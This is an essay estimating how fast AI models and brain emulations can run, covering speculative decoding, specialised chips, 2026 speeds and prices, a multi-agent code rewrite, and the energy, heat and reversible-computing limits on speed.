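A language model processes existing text faster than it generates new text, and speculative decoding uses this difference to speed up generation. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model processes the whole draft in a single pass. If the large model gives a drafted token at least as high a probability as the small model did, the program keeps the token. Otherwise, it keeps the token with a probability equal to the large model's probability divided by the small model's. At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement for the rejected token, using probabilities that correct for the small model's errors. The resulting text has exactly the same statistics as text generated by the large model alone.

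If the program accepts each token with probability a and the draft is k tokens long, Erdil gives the average number of tokens per pass as

(1 − a^k) ÷ (1 − a)

With a = 0.8 and k = 5, each round produces an average of 3.4 tokens. If the small model generates a token in a tenth of the time the large model needs for one pass, each round takes as long as 1.5 passes of the large model, and the text appears 2.2 times faster. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70% to 90% for pairs of Llama models. He calculates that at the same cost per token, speculative decoding makes Llama 3 70B 66% faster and Llama 3.1 405B twice as fast.

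Speculative decoding can't speed up generation much further unless the small model's guesses improve. If the large model accepts 80% of the guesses, it would produce only five tokens per pass on average, even if the drafts were endless and took no time to generate. The gain is smallest where the text is hard to predict, which in a chain of reasoning may include the most important steps.

Diffusion language models generate a block of tokens together instead of writing them in order. They start with blank or random tokens and revise the whole block in every pass until the text is finished. A model that completes 200 tokens in 20 passes averages ten per pass. The passes still have to run one after another. Within a pass, the model chooses each token independently of the others, so using fewer passes tends to make the text worse.

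### Memory on the chip

A graphics processor keeps the model's weights in separate memory chips beside it. Some newer designs keep them on the processor itself, in the kind of memory ordinary chips use for small caches. AI Central's *Cerebras* describes this memory as roughly 1,000 times faster, but it takes up far more silicon and costs much more per gigabyte. According to Erdil, chips from the company Groq held only about 230 megabytes each, so a 70-gigabyte model would need around 300 of them, and each token would have to pass through a long line of chips. Cerebras, another chip company, makes each chip from a whole silicon wafer and fits 44 gigabytes on it.

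The gain in speed is much smaller than the gain in bandwidth. Groq's chips read up to 80 terabytes per second, 24 times as fast as the H100's 3.3. In 2024, Groq's service was generally only two to three times faster than the fastest service on Nvidia chips. This is close to what Erdil's formula predicts, which is the cube root of 24, or about 2.9.

On the newest wafers, reading the weights takes almost no time. Cerebras (2026) gives the bandwidth of each wafer in its CS-4 system as 43.2 petabytes per second, enough to read all 44 gigabytes of the wafer's memory in about a microsecond. The company claims that the CS-4, which has three wafers, produces more than 4,400 tokens per second for each user of GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI. At 4,400 tokens per second, each token takes 227 microseconds, and reading the full memory of all three wafers in turn would take only about 3 microseconds.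 The rest of the time must go to arithmetic, moving intermediate results and waiting.

Communication delay becomes important again for very large models. A signal takes at least 2 microseconds to get from one Cerebras wafer to the next. Cerebras says it can link enough wafers to run models with more than 50 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, such a model would fill over 1,100 wafers. A token passing through them in turn would spend 2.3 milliseconds travelling between wafers, which limits the speed to about 440 tokens per second without speculative decoding.

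A designer could also build the weights into the circuit, so that the chip would not have to fetch them from memory. The engineer who answered Erdil's earlier post on clock speeds proposed something similar, with a separate multiplier for every connection. A chip with its weights fixed in the wiring could run only one model, and signals would still have to cross every layer and every gap between chips.

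### Speeds in 2026

OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (August 2026) announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras hardware at up to 750 tokens per second, which OpenAI describes as up to 14 times the standard speed. If both figures refer to the same conditions, the standard speed is about 54 tokens per second.

Independent measurements of Anthropic's models give similar speeds. In *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, Er (2026) writes for Cerebras that the new service is 11 times faster than Claude Fable 5 and five times faster than Claude Opus 4.8 in its fast mode. These ratios imply about 68 tokens per second for Fable 5 and 150 for Opus 4.8 in fast mode. Er takes the Claude speeds from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services. The comparison favors Cerebras because it uses the new service's maximum speed but ordinary measured speeds for the Claude models. Anthropic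 says its fast mode is up to 2.5 times faster than normal, so Opus 4.8 would normally run at 60 tokens per second or somewhat more.

Leading models in 2026 seem to run at 50 to 70 tokens per second unless the customer pays for more. In 2024, Erdil calculated a speed of 50 tokens per second for an operator who wanted to use the chips efficiently. Chips have improved a great deal since then, but developers seem to have used the improvement mainly to make models more capable and to lower costs.

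Smaller models run much faster on specialised hardware. *Enterprise AI Inference Groq LPX vs Cerebras CS-4* (Hart, 2026) gives speeds for two open models, and AI Central gives a speed for a lightweight coding model from OpenAI. All the figures appear to come from developers or chip makers, and most are peak speeds.

| Model | Hardware | Tokens per second | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Cerebras CS-4 | over 4,400 | Cerebras |
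| Gemma 4 31B | Groq LPX | up to 3,431 | Hart |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Cerebras CS-4 | 2,100–2,500 | Hart |
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | Cerebras | over 1,000 | AI Central |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Ultrafast | Cerebras | up to 750 | OpenAI |

GPT-OSS-120B is the fastest in spite of its size because it uses only a small fraction of its weights for each token.

### What laboratories charge for speed

Several laboratories now sell the same model at more than one speed. Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation lists speeds of up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second from "the same model with a faster inference configuration", with no change in its abilities. According to *Claude Opus 5 (Fast)*, a page from the reseller Vercel, the mode gives each request more computing power. Smaller batches would have this effect, but Anthropic doesn't describe its method.

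The price of this extra speed has varied widely. When Anthropic introduced the mode for Claude Opus 4.6, it charged $150 per million output tokens instead of the usual $25, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. For Opus 4.8, the fast price was $50, with the standard price still at $25, according to *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode*. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 in its Codex coding tool at 1.5 times the speed for 2.5 times the price, according to the technology site devtake.

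| Model | Speed multiple | Price multiple | Price multiple per speed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.5 | 6 | 2.4 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.8 |

The price per token rose almost with the square of the speed for Opus 4.6, but more slowly than the speed for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8's fast mode costs twice as much per token and runs up to 2.5 times as fast, so a job that uses the same number of tokens costs twice as much and finishes in as little as 40% of the time. Running the model continuously in fast mode costs up to five times as much per hour, because it produces up to 2.5 times as many tokens at twice the price each.

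The physical cost of speed can't have changed threefold between two versions of Claude released a few months apart, unless Anthropic also changed its hardware or software. At least part of the fall probably came from the company's margins or from how much fast capacity it had to sell. These prices are therefore only loose evidence about cost, but they do show that a moderate speedup of about 2.5 times needn't cost much more per token. This fits Erdil's calculation that the cost per token rises steeply near the maximum speed.

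Customers who can wait pay less. Devtake reports that OpenAI charged half the standard price for GPT-5.5 when it could schedule the work at its convenience, and 2.5 times the standard price for priority service, a fivefold difference for the same tokens. Erdil found that the speeds companies offered in 2024 made sense if a typical customer valued a token eight times as much when the model wrote twice as fast.

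### Tokens and thought

People speak at about 150 words per minute, or roughly 3 tokens per second. A leading model at its standard speed produces text about 20 times faster than that, GPT-5.6 Sol in Ultrafast mode is 250 times faster, and GPT-OSS-120B on a CS-4 is almost 1,500 times faster.

These ratios compare rates of output, which can be very different from rates of thought. A chess player may think for ten minutes and then announce a move in two words. A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token, whether it is choosing a chess move or the word "the", so it has to write more tokens to think for longer. Its token count therefore includes much of the thinking that a person would do silently.

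The ratios also depend on which human activity the models are compared with. *Ultra Instinct*, an essay about the reaction times of AI systems, converts the estimate of 10 bits per second for conscious human thought into one token per second, assuming a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens. Using that figure as the baseline would triple all three ratios.

The time to finish a task is a better measure of speed than tokens per second. In the earlier example, a 10,000-token chain of reasoning gave a speedup of 3× at 50 tokens per second. At 750 tokens per second, the speedup would be 45×. If the model needed 100,000 tokens for the same problem, the speedups would drop to 0.3× and 4.5×. Models differ in how many tokens they need for the same problem, so a model that generates tokens more slowly can finish first if it makes fewer false starts.

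Token rates also leave out the delay before the first token. *Ultra Instinct* puts this delay at about half a second for a large model, and half a second to a second for systems that hold spoken conversations. It also estimates that people in conversation respond to each other five to ten times per second. A model can therefore write far faster than a person speaks and still be slower to react. Anthropic says its fast mode is mainly meant to raise the output rate, so a customer who pays for it may wait just as long for the first token.

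### One fast mind or many copies

In May 2026, a single engineer used Claude to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript code, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that 535,496 lines of Zig became a working Rust program in 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. He created Bun and works for Anthropic, which owns it, so he isn't a neutral judge. But he reports that the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests before he merged it, with none skipped or deleted, and that it introduced 19 known faults, since fixed.

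Finishing in 11 days instead of a year is a 33-fold gain in calendar time, mostly from running many copies of Claude. Sumner used about 50 automated workflows over the 11 days, running up to four at a time with 16 copies in each. Typically, one copy wrote or fixed code, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections.

A rough calculation separates each copy's speed from the effect of running many copies. Three engineers working 2,000 hours each in a year would put in 6,000 hours. The project took 264 hours, so the copies together worked at the pace of about 23 engineers. Divided among 64 copies, that is about a third of an engineer each. Often fewer than 64 copies were running, which would raise the figure, and the copies spent much of their time checking each other's work. Even so, each copy's pace on this project seems to have been closer to a person's than to the 20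 times faster that its token rate suggests.

The token count supports the same conclusion. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, which cost around $165,000 together with the tokens they read. They wrote about 730 tokens per second in total, close to the peak speed of a single Ultrafast model, but each of 64 copies would have averaged only 11. The released version of Fable 5 has an implied speed of 68 tokens per second, though Sumner used an earlier version for much of the work. At that speed, 64 copies writing continuously would have produced all the text in less than two days. In that case, a model that wrote ten times faster would have saved less than two of the 11 days. The saving would have been greater if far fewer copies were usually active, because writing would then have taken up more of the time.

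Much of the remaining time went into stages that had to follow one another. The copies had added more than 750,000 lines by the afternoon of 4 May, but none of the code worked yet. They had to get it to compile before they could run the tests, and run the tests before they could fix what failed. After the first full run, the copies took two days to reduce the number of failing test files from 972 to 23, and another day and a half to get the program to pass every test on Linux. Faster token generation would not have shortened the waits for tests, some of which took more than a minute each, or the minutes-long wait when a slow search command froze the disk.

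Within each stage, the work was unusually easy to divide. Different copies could translate Bun's 1,448 files of code at the same time, and when the compiler found about 16,000 errors, 64 copies could work on them in parallel. Most of those copies would have had nothing to do on a proof in which each month's work depends on the previous month's.

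## Heat as a limit on speed

A computer turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, so whoever runs a digital mind has to remove as much power as they supply. That power is

power = energy per operation × operations per subjective second × speedup

The usual operation in a brain simulation is the synaptic event, the delivery of one impulse to one receiving neuron. Schöfmann and colleagues measured the energy per event in their record simulation of a square millimetre of cortex. They recorded the power drawn by the four Graphcore chips every tenth of a second while simulating 15 minutes of activity. The chips used about 11,400 joules, or 13 nanojoules (billionths of a joule) per synaptic event.

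That comes to 12.6 joules per simulated second. A living human brain, with about 330,000 times as many synapses, uses 20.

### Powering a human-sized brain

Suppose a human brain has 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second. An emulation at human speed would then need

13 × 10⁻⁹ joules × 10¹⁴ per second = 1.3 megawatts

and one at 1,000× would need 1.3 gigawatts. The brain's 20 watts come to 0.2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per event, 65,000 times less. Not all of the 20 watts goes to synapses. *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* puts their share at 80%, while the rodent figures in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks* put the effects of impulses on receiving cells at 50%. Counting only that energy would lower the brain's figure to between 0.1 and 0.16 picojoules.

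Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that in November 2026 the largest AI data centre, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle, could supply its computers with about 1,037 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. New Carlisle's full supply could run one emulation at about 790×. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028, enough to run one emulation at 1,700×.

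Both speedups are optimistic. The 13 nanojoules cover only the chips, not the servers that control them or the network needed to link more than a million of them. The figures from Epoch AI also leave out cooling, and Epoch AI assumes that a site's total power at peak is 1.2 to 1.4 times what its computers use.

The calculation also assumes that the energy per event is the same at every speed, but in practice it tends to rise with speed. In one test that Schöfmann and colleagues list, a server with two AMD processors ran the cortical model at 1.5× and used 330 nanojoules per event. Two such servers reached 1.9× but used 480 nanojoules per event, so the simulation ran 26% faster on 84% more power. Raising the clock rate instead would increase power according to the cube rule.

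The number of events per second is uncertain by at least a factor of ten either way. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) estimates 10¹³ to 10¹⁵, based on 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses that each receive 0.1 to 1 impulses per second. An emulation at human speed would need 130 kilowatts at the low end and 13 megawatts at the high end, and New Carlisle could run it at 7,900 times human speed in the first case and 79 times in the second.

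Carlsmith's firing rates are lower than the few impulses per second that Zheng and Meister give for the cortex. He suspects that recordings miss many neurons that hardly ever fire. He also relies on a 2003 calculation by the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who found that an average of 1.8 impulses per second across cortical neurons would use more energy than the whole brain consumes. That limit may be too low, because the same energy would support more impulses if each one used less. *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports that impulses use much less energy than the standard energy budgets assumed, because the sodium that enters the cell is only 25% above the theoretical minimum.

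### Where the energy goes

The energy per event on the cortical model has fallen about 750-fold since 2018:

| Year | Hardware | Nanojoules per event | Power for 10¹⁴ events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 24 Intel server processors | 9,940 | 990 MW |
| 2018 | One Nvidia V100 | 470 | 47 MW |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, new software | 601 | 60 MW |
| 2022 | Two AMD server processors | 330 | 33 MW |
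| 2023 | One Nvidia RTX 4090 | 74 | 7.4 MW |
| 2023 | neuroAIx | 48 | 4.8 MW |
| 2024 | One Agilex 7 FPGA | 21 | 2.1 MW |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 13 | 1.3 MW |

Part of the fall comes from the teams measuring different things. For example, the neuroAIx figure includes memory and other parts on the circuit boards, but the Graphcore figure doesn't.

Arithmetic accounts for almost none of the 13 nanojoules. Delivering an impulse takes one addition, for which *Neuromorphic Decoding and Dynamical Image Reconstruction* (2026) uses a conventional figure of 0.9 picojoules on 45-nanometre chips. That is less than a ten-thousandth of the total, and the much newer Graphcore chips probably use even less energy per addition. The rest must go mostly to looking up synapses, exchanging impulses and powering idle circuits.

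Chips with separate memory also have to move data further. *Brain Efficiency*, a LessWrong essay by Jacob Cannell, estimates the energy this takes. A brain-sized network has about 10¹⁵ bits of connection strengths, and a large GPU's memory is about 3 centimetres from its processor. Moving all those bits that far takes about 3,000 joules, so doing it 100 times per second takes 300 kilowatts. The brain stores each connection's strength at the synapse, where it is used. Only the neurons' outputs have to travel long distances, and there are about 10,000 times fewer outputs than conn

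ections.

The power needed per mind can look low when many minds share hardware. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell estimates that 1,000 GPUs could run 1,000 brain-sized networks on about a megawatt, or a kilowatt each. But this again relies on batching, which works here only because all the networks would have the same connection strengths. A single fast mind would have no other networks to share the hardware with.

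Chips designed to simulate neurons use less energy because they keep memory and computing together. *Adaptive Surrogate Gradients for Sequential Reinforcement Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which trains a network to fly a small drone, estimates the network's energy use with figures for Intel's Loihi chip of 23.6 picojoules per synaptic event and 81 picojoules per neuron update. With these figures, 10¹⁴ synaptic events per second would take only 2.4 kilowatts. But updating 10¹¹ neurons every 0.1 milliseconds would take another 81 kilowatts, so most of the energy would go to updating neurons that aren't firing. Loihi also restricts the precision of synapses and the behaviour of neurons, so the comparison with the cortical model is loose.

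The 1.3-megawatt figure could also be too low because of the energy needed to update neurons. A neuron in the cortical model receives about 12,400 impulses per second, but a neuron in the whole brain would receive only 1,000, assuming 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ events per second. The whole brain therefore needs more neuron updates per event. If the Graphcore chips' energy use depended entirely on the number of neurons, the whole brain would need 16 megawatts at human speed. The true figure is probably much nearer to 1.3 megawatts, because updates take the smallest share of the chips' time.

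### The Landauer limit

In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information must release a minimum amount of heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so two possible states become one. If the bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, this lowers the memory's entropy, a measure of how many states it could be in, by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin). Total entropy can't fall, so the entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much.

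The physicist Jess Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate between energy and entropy in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), notes from interviews for Carlsmith's study. Adding a given amount of entropy to surroundings at temperature T costs T times that amount in heat, so erasing the bit releases at least

E = kT ln 2

or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute explains in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020) that this formula covers only the simplest case. In general, the minimum depends on how far the entropy falls. A bit that is already 0 nine times out of ten has less entropy to lose, so erasing it can cost a little under half as much.

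In 2012 physicists in France and Germany tested the limit with a glass bead 2 micrometres wide, floating in water. A laser created two neighbouring traps, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier between the traps, pushed the bead towards one side and raised the barrier again. The average heat released per erasure approached kT ln 2 as the team took longer over each one, up to tens of seconds. Later experiments with other trapped particles and tiny magnets gave similar results. Riedel notes that these experiments used very specialised devices, and that useful, scalable computers are nowhere near the limit.

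The brain is not close to the thermodynamic minimum either, if one counts a synaptic event as a single bit. Its 20 watts are enough for about 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures per second, or 70 million per synaptic event. The Graphcore chips use enough energy for more than four trillion erasures per event. A synapse may do more than erase one bit, but hardly 70 million times more. Carlsmith cites a 1998 study by the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues, which found that cells and synapses use 10⁵ to 10⁸ times the minimum energy.

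### How efficient the brain is

Eliezer Yudkowsky has claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell argues in an essay that the brain is within a factor of ten or so of the efficiency limit for any practical computer of its size.

By his account, a switch that uses only the Landauer energy would be wrong about half the time, and reliable logic needs roughly 50 times as much, Frank's figure of about 1 electronvolt. He argues that a signal in an ordinary wire uses about another electronvolt for each nanometre it travels. This predicts about 100 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit per millimetre, which is close to what real chips use. The same calculation gives 0.1 to 1 watt for all the brain's wiring.

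Cannell treats a synaptic event as an analog multiplication whose result is represented by the number of ions that cross the membrane. That number varies randomly, so a precise result requires many ions. He calculates that 8 bits of precision require about 100,000, which matches estimates of how many cross a real synapse. At 0.1 electronvolts or less per ion, the brain's synapses would need another 0.1 to 1 watt. Wires and synapses together could then account for up to a fifth of the 10 watts he assumes the brain uses.

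*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, disputes each part. A reliable bit needs a large signal energy, but the laws of physics allow a machine to recover most of it afterwards. Only kT ln 2 has to become heat, however reliable the bit is. Moving information requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. A computer also doesn't have to multiply with ions. Cannell's method takes about 6,000 electronvolts for an 8-bit multiplication, while the minimum heat released by a digital multiplication that erased both its inputs is less than 0.32 electronvolts.

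Cannell answered that his limit applies only to conventional computers, which turn all of the signal energy into heat at each step. Recovering that energy requires reversible computing, and he doubts it will ever be practical at room temperature. He also said that the figure of 0.32 electronvolts left out the wiring inside a real multiplier. But he accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

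That concession settles most of the argument about physics in favour of the reply. It leaves Cannell's case as an engineering forecast that depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits. In his model, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many ions. Cannell cites measurements of around 5 bits for the average synapse in the hippocampus, which would take 64 times fewer ions than 8 bits. He argues that the most precise synapses account for most of the total, but Carlsmith collects several estimates of only a few bits, and some as low as one.

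The two physicists Carlsmith consulted also doubt that brains are close to the limit. Wolpert helped show that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come within a factor of about 100 of Landauer's bound, but he expects neurons to be much less efficient because they use such complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. Riedel points out that most of what happens in a brain, such as cell maintenance, produces heat without computing anything.

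This dispute has limited bearing on speed. Even if Cannell is right that no conventional machine can ever beat the brain's 20 watts, a machine that equalled the brain's efficiency would need 20 kilowatts to run at 1,000 times its speed and 20 megawatts at a million times. New Carlisle could power about fifty minds at the higher speed. Today's chips use 65,000 times more energy per event than the brain, and this is what limits speed now, but both sides agree that this much improvement is physically possible.

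### The room left in chips

It is uncertain how much of that gap ordinary engineering can close. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, starts from about 10¹³ arithmetic operations per joule for current chips. It uses Epoch AI's estimate that the present kind of chip could improve about 200-fold. To find the ultimate limit for conventional computing, it assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about 10 bits. Landauer's limit then allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, about three million times more than today. Wolpert's 2020 estimate of the gap for silicon computers was larger, at seven or eight orders of magnitude.

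Today's chips can do 10¹³ operations per joule, or 0.1 picojoules per operation, which is half of what the brain uses per synaptic event. Carlsmith thinks that 10¹⁵ operations per second are probably enough to match a human brain's abilities, given the right software. At that efficiency, this much arithmetic would take 100 watts, or 100 kilowatts at 1,000 times human speed. But chips are that efficient only when they process large batches, which a single fast mind mostly can't provide.

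For emulations, the effect of better hardware is easiest to see by fixing the power at one gigawatt and the event rate at 10¹⁴ per second:

| Energy per synaptic event | Power at human speed | Power at 1,000× | Speedup on 1 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 nJ (Graphcore, 2026) | 1.3 MW | 1.3 GW | 760× |
| 66 pJ (200 times better) | 6.6 kW | 6.6 MW | 150,000× |
| 0.2 pJ (human brain) | 20 W | 20 kW | 50,000,000× |

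The middle row assumes that the energy needed to move data falls as quickly as the energy needed for arithmetic. Cannell notes that the energy needed to send signals along wires has fallen only slightly as transistors have shrunk, so most of a 200-fold gain would have to come from keeping synapses closer to the circuits that use them. The last column accounts only for power. The machine would be too large for signals to cross it in time long before it reached 50 million times human speed.

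### Getting the heat out

How hard it is to cool a chip depends on its heat flux, the power that leaves through each square metre of surface. An Nvidia H100 uses up to 700 watts in about 8 square centimetres of silicon, which is close to a million watts per square metre. Special cooling can remove more heat than this. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford University removed 7.9 million watts per square metre from a test chip by pumping water through grooves about 50 micrometres wide.

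Cannell estimates the brain's heat flux at 1,000 watts per square metre, assuming it releases 10 watts through a surface of 0.01 square metres. In his example, a machine with the brain's size and efficiency running at 1,000 times human speed would release 10 kilowatts, or a million watts per square metre, which is about the heat flux of a GPU. At a million times human speed it would release 10 megawatts, and if the heat could leave only as radiation, the machine's surface would have to be hotter than the Sun's. A real brain's surface is several times larger than he assumes, but that makes little difference at such speeds.

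A very fast mind therefore needs hardware larger than a brain, to spread out the heat. But signals take longer to cross larger hardware, which slows the mind down.

### Size against delay

A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not as an engineering estimate, shows where the two requirements meet. Let the hardware be a cube with sides of length L, which uses power P₁ at human speed and P₁S at speedup S. If each of its six faces can shed heat at flux q, then 6qL² has to be at least P₁S, and the smallest possible cube has

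L = √(P₁S ÷ 6q)

Signals have to cross the cube quickly enough to keep the mind's parts in step. If a signal may take a time T to cross the brain at human speed, it may take only T/S at speedup S. At signal speed v, this requires L/v ≤ T/S. Putting in the smallest L and solving for S gives

S ≤ (T·v·√(6q/P₁))^(2/3)

If T is 10 milliseconds, signals travel at 10⁸ metres per second (a third of the speed of light) and q is a million watts per square metre, the limit for hardware as efficient as the brain (P₁ = 20 watts) is about 670,000×. The cube would be 1.5 metres wide and use 13 megawatts. This value of T lies between the 1.25 milliseconds of the fastest nerve fibres and the 100 or more that activity takes to spread across the cortex.

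For hardware that needs 1.3 megawatts at human speed, the limit is about 17,000 times human speed. At that limit, the machine would be a cube 60 metres wide and use 22 gigawatts, almost ten times as much as the largest data centre planned for 2028. With chips like those of 2026, the power supply would therefore limit speed long before the machine's size did.

The assumptions change the limits as follows:

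| Change | P₁ = 20 W | P₁ = 1.3 MW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 670,000× | 17,000× |
| T = 1.25 ms | 170,000× | 4,200× |
| T = 100 ms | 3,100,000× | 77,000× |
| q = 10⁷ W/m² | 1,400,000× | 36,000× |

Better cooling helps little, because the limit rises only with the cube root of q. Removing ten times as much heat allows a smaller cube, but the mind can run only about twice as fast. Energy efficiency follows the same rule, so hardware that used a thousandth of the energy could run ten times faster. The allowed delay matters more, and it depends on how much of a mind's work needs signals from its far side.

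The formula ignores the time spent computing, so real machines would be slower. It also assumes that heat can easily reach the surface. In a solid block of silicon 1.5 metres wide, the centre would have to be thousands of degrees hotter than the faces for the heat to flow out. Any such machine would need coolant channels running through it, much as blood vessels carry heat out of the brain.

With channels throughout the cube, the area in contact with the coolant grows with the volume, and the outer faces no longer have to shed the heat. But the coolant still has to enter through a face. A cubic metre of water absorbs about 84 megajoules as it warms by 20 degrees. If the cube is one metre wide, the channels take up a quarter of one face, and water flows in at 1 metre per second, the water can carry away 21 megawatts. In the original calculation, the six faces of a cube that size shed 6 megawatts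 in total.

The channels thus remove 3.5 times as much heat, and the limits rise by a factor of the cube root of 3.5, to about 1,000,000× for 20 watts and 25,000× for 1.3 megawatts. Pumping the water ten times faster would roughly double both limits, but the pumps would need at least a hundred times as much power.

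## Reversible computing and the energy price of speed

Better transistors can reduce the heat from conventional chips only so far. Frank (2022), in *The Reversible Computing Scaling Path*, expects the energy per bit in such chips to level off at about 1,000 electronvolts. If thermal noise were the only limit, a single narrow transistor could work with about 2 electronvolts. But fast logic needs transistors 10 to 20 times wider, and each gate has to drive several others and charge the wires that lead to them.

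Reversible computing could go far below that level, and even below the Landauer limit, by not erasing information and returning most of the signal energy to the power supply. The circuits have to switch gradually to do this, so running them faster takes more energy.

### A gate that can run backwards

If an ordinary AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10, and the output doesn't show which. Frank (2020) defines an operation as logically reversible if no two starting states can lead to the same final state. The AND gate isn't reversible by this definition, so it has to release heat.

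The Toffoli gate computes AND reversibly. It takes three bits, a, b and c, and flips c if a and b are both 1. If c starts at 0, the gate does the following:

| a, b, c before | a, b, c after |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

The last bit is now a AND b, but the four results are all different, and applying the gate again restores the original bits. With enough spare bits set to known values, Toffoli gates can compute anything that ordinary gates can.

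Frank adds that an operation has to be reversible only for the states that can occur. Copying a bit into a memory location is reversible if that location always holds 0 beforehand, because a later step can use the original to turn the copy back into 0.

### Bennett's method

A long calculation with reversible gates leaves intermediate results in memory, and erasing them would release the heat that the gates had avoided. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way to clear them without erasing them. The computer keeps every intermediate result as it calculates, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns everything except the copy to its original state.

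The method takes about twice as many steps and needs enough memory to hold the whole trail. If each of the 10¹⁴ synaptic events in a subjective second added ten bits to the trail, that second would require 10¹⁵ bits, the same as Jacob Cannell's estimate for storing all the brain's connection strengths.

In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by taking more steps. The computer saves its state halfway through the calculation, continues from there to the end, and then repeats the first half in reverse to clear the halfway state. It can treat each half in the same way, and each half of a half. For a calculation divided into 1,024 sections, the choices include:

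| Method | Most states saved at once | Sections run, forwards or backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Save the state after every section | 1,024 | 2,047 |
| Use 32 groups of 32 sections | 63 | 3,969 |
| Halve repeatedly | 11 | 59,049 |

An emulation can still erase its old state once it has saved the new one and cleared its intermediate results. Erasing 10¹⁵ bits at the Landauer limit would release only 3 microjoules, so doing this every few minutes would use almost no energy. Because a message leaves traces in both the sender and the receiver, Hanson expects reversible emulations to coordinate so that they can undo their messages within an agreed period.

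Undoing the work needn't slow a digital mind's thinking. The answer is ready before the backward run starts, so a second set of hardware can continue from it while the first undoes its intermediate steps. Bennett's method therefore reduces throughput, or requires extra hardware, more than it increases latency.

Reversibility appears to have disadvantages and no benefits if one counts only steps and memory, and Frank (1999) gives a proof of this in *Reversibility for Efficient Computing*. The case for reversibility depends on how much the heat from computation matters.

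### Switching gradually

An ordinary gate charges a wire by connecting it to a supply at a fixed voltage V. At first the whole voltage lies across the transistor, and the charge loses energy as it flows through this voltage drop. Charging a wire of capacitance C turns ½CV² into heat, and discharging it produces the same amount, whatever the resistance.

In adiabatic operation the supply voltage rises gradually, so it stays only slightly ahead of the voltage on the wire. If the rise takes a time T, the current is CV/T. With resistance R in the path, the loss is

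(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T) × CV²

as Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, derive for a T much longer than RC. If RC is 1 picosecond and T is 100 picoseconds, the loss is 2% of what an ordinary gate loses when it charges the same wire. If T is 1,000 picoseconds, it is 0.2%. A device that runs ten times slower therefore wastes about a tenth as much energy per operation, and a hundredth as much per second.

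The formula is approximate because a real gate's resistance changes while the voltage rises, as *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic* (2026) notes. Slowing an adiabatic circuit saves energy even if the voltage stays the same, which is not true of an ordinary chip.

After the operation, the supply voltage falls gradually and the charge flows back. Engineers call this oscillating supply a power clock because it provides both energy and timing.

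Adiabatic switching also requires reversible logic. A transistor that turns on while there is a voltage across it wastes energy in a sudden rush of current, and slowing the clock doesn't reduce that loss. To avoid it, the circuit has to bring the supply to the wire's voltage before connecting the two. That voltage depends on which bit the wire holds, so the circuit must have kept the information that produced the bit or be able to recompute that information.

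### The cheapest rate

A slower device wastes less energy, but its owner has to pay for it for longer. Suppose an operation takes time t. Renting the device for that time costs h·t, where h is the rent per second. Energy and cooling cost a/t, where a depends on the circuit and on the price of energy. The total cost per operation is

h·t + a/t

The cost of an operation, ht + a/t, has slope h − a/t², which is zero at t = √(a/h). At that point hardware costs √(ah), energy and cooling together cost the same amount, and the total is 2√(ah).

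Hanson's *A Future Of Pipes* (2013) gives an equivalent proof that owners of reversible computers will spend half their budget on hardware and half on energy and cooling. *The Age of Em* applies this result to emulations. The proof assumes that cooling costs the same per unit of heat at any scale. Hanson argues that this is nearly true because, with branching pipes, the share of a city's volume needed for cooling grows only with the logarithm of that volume.

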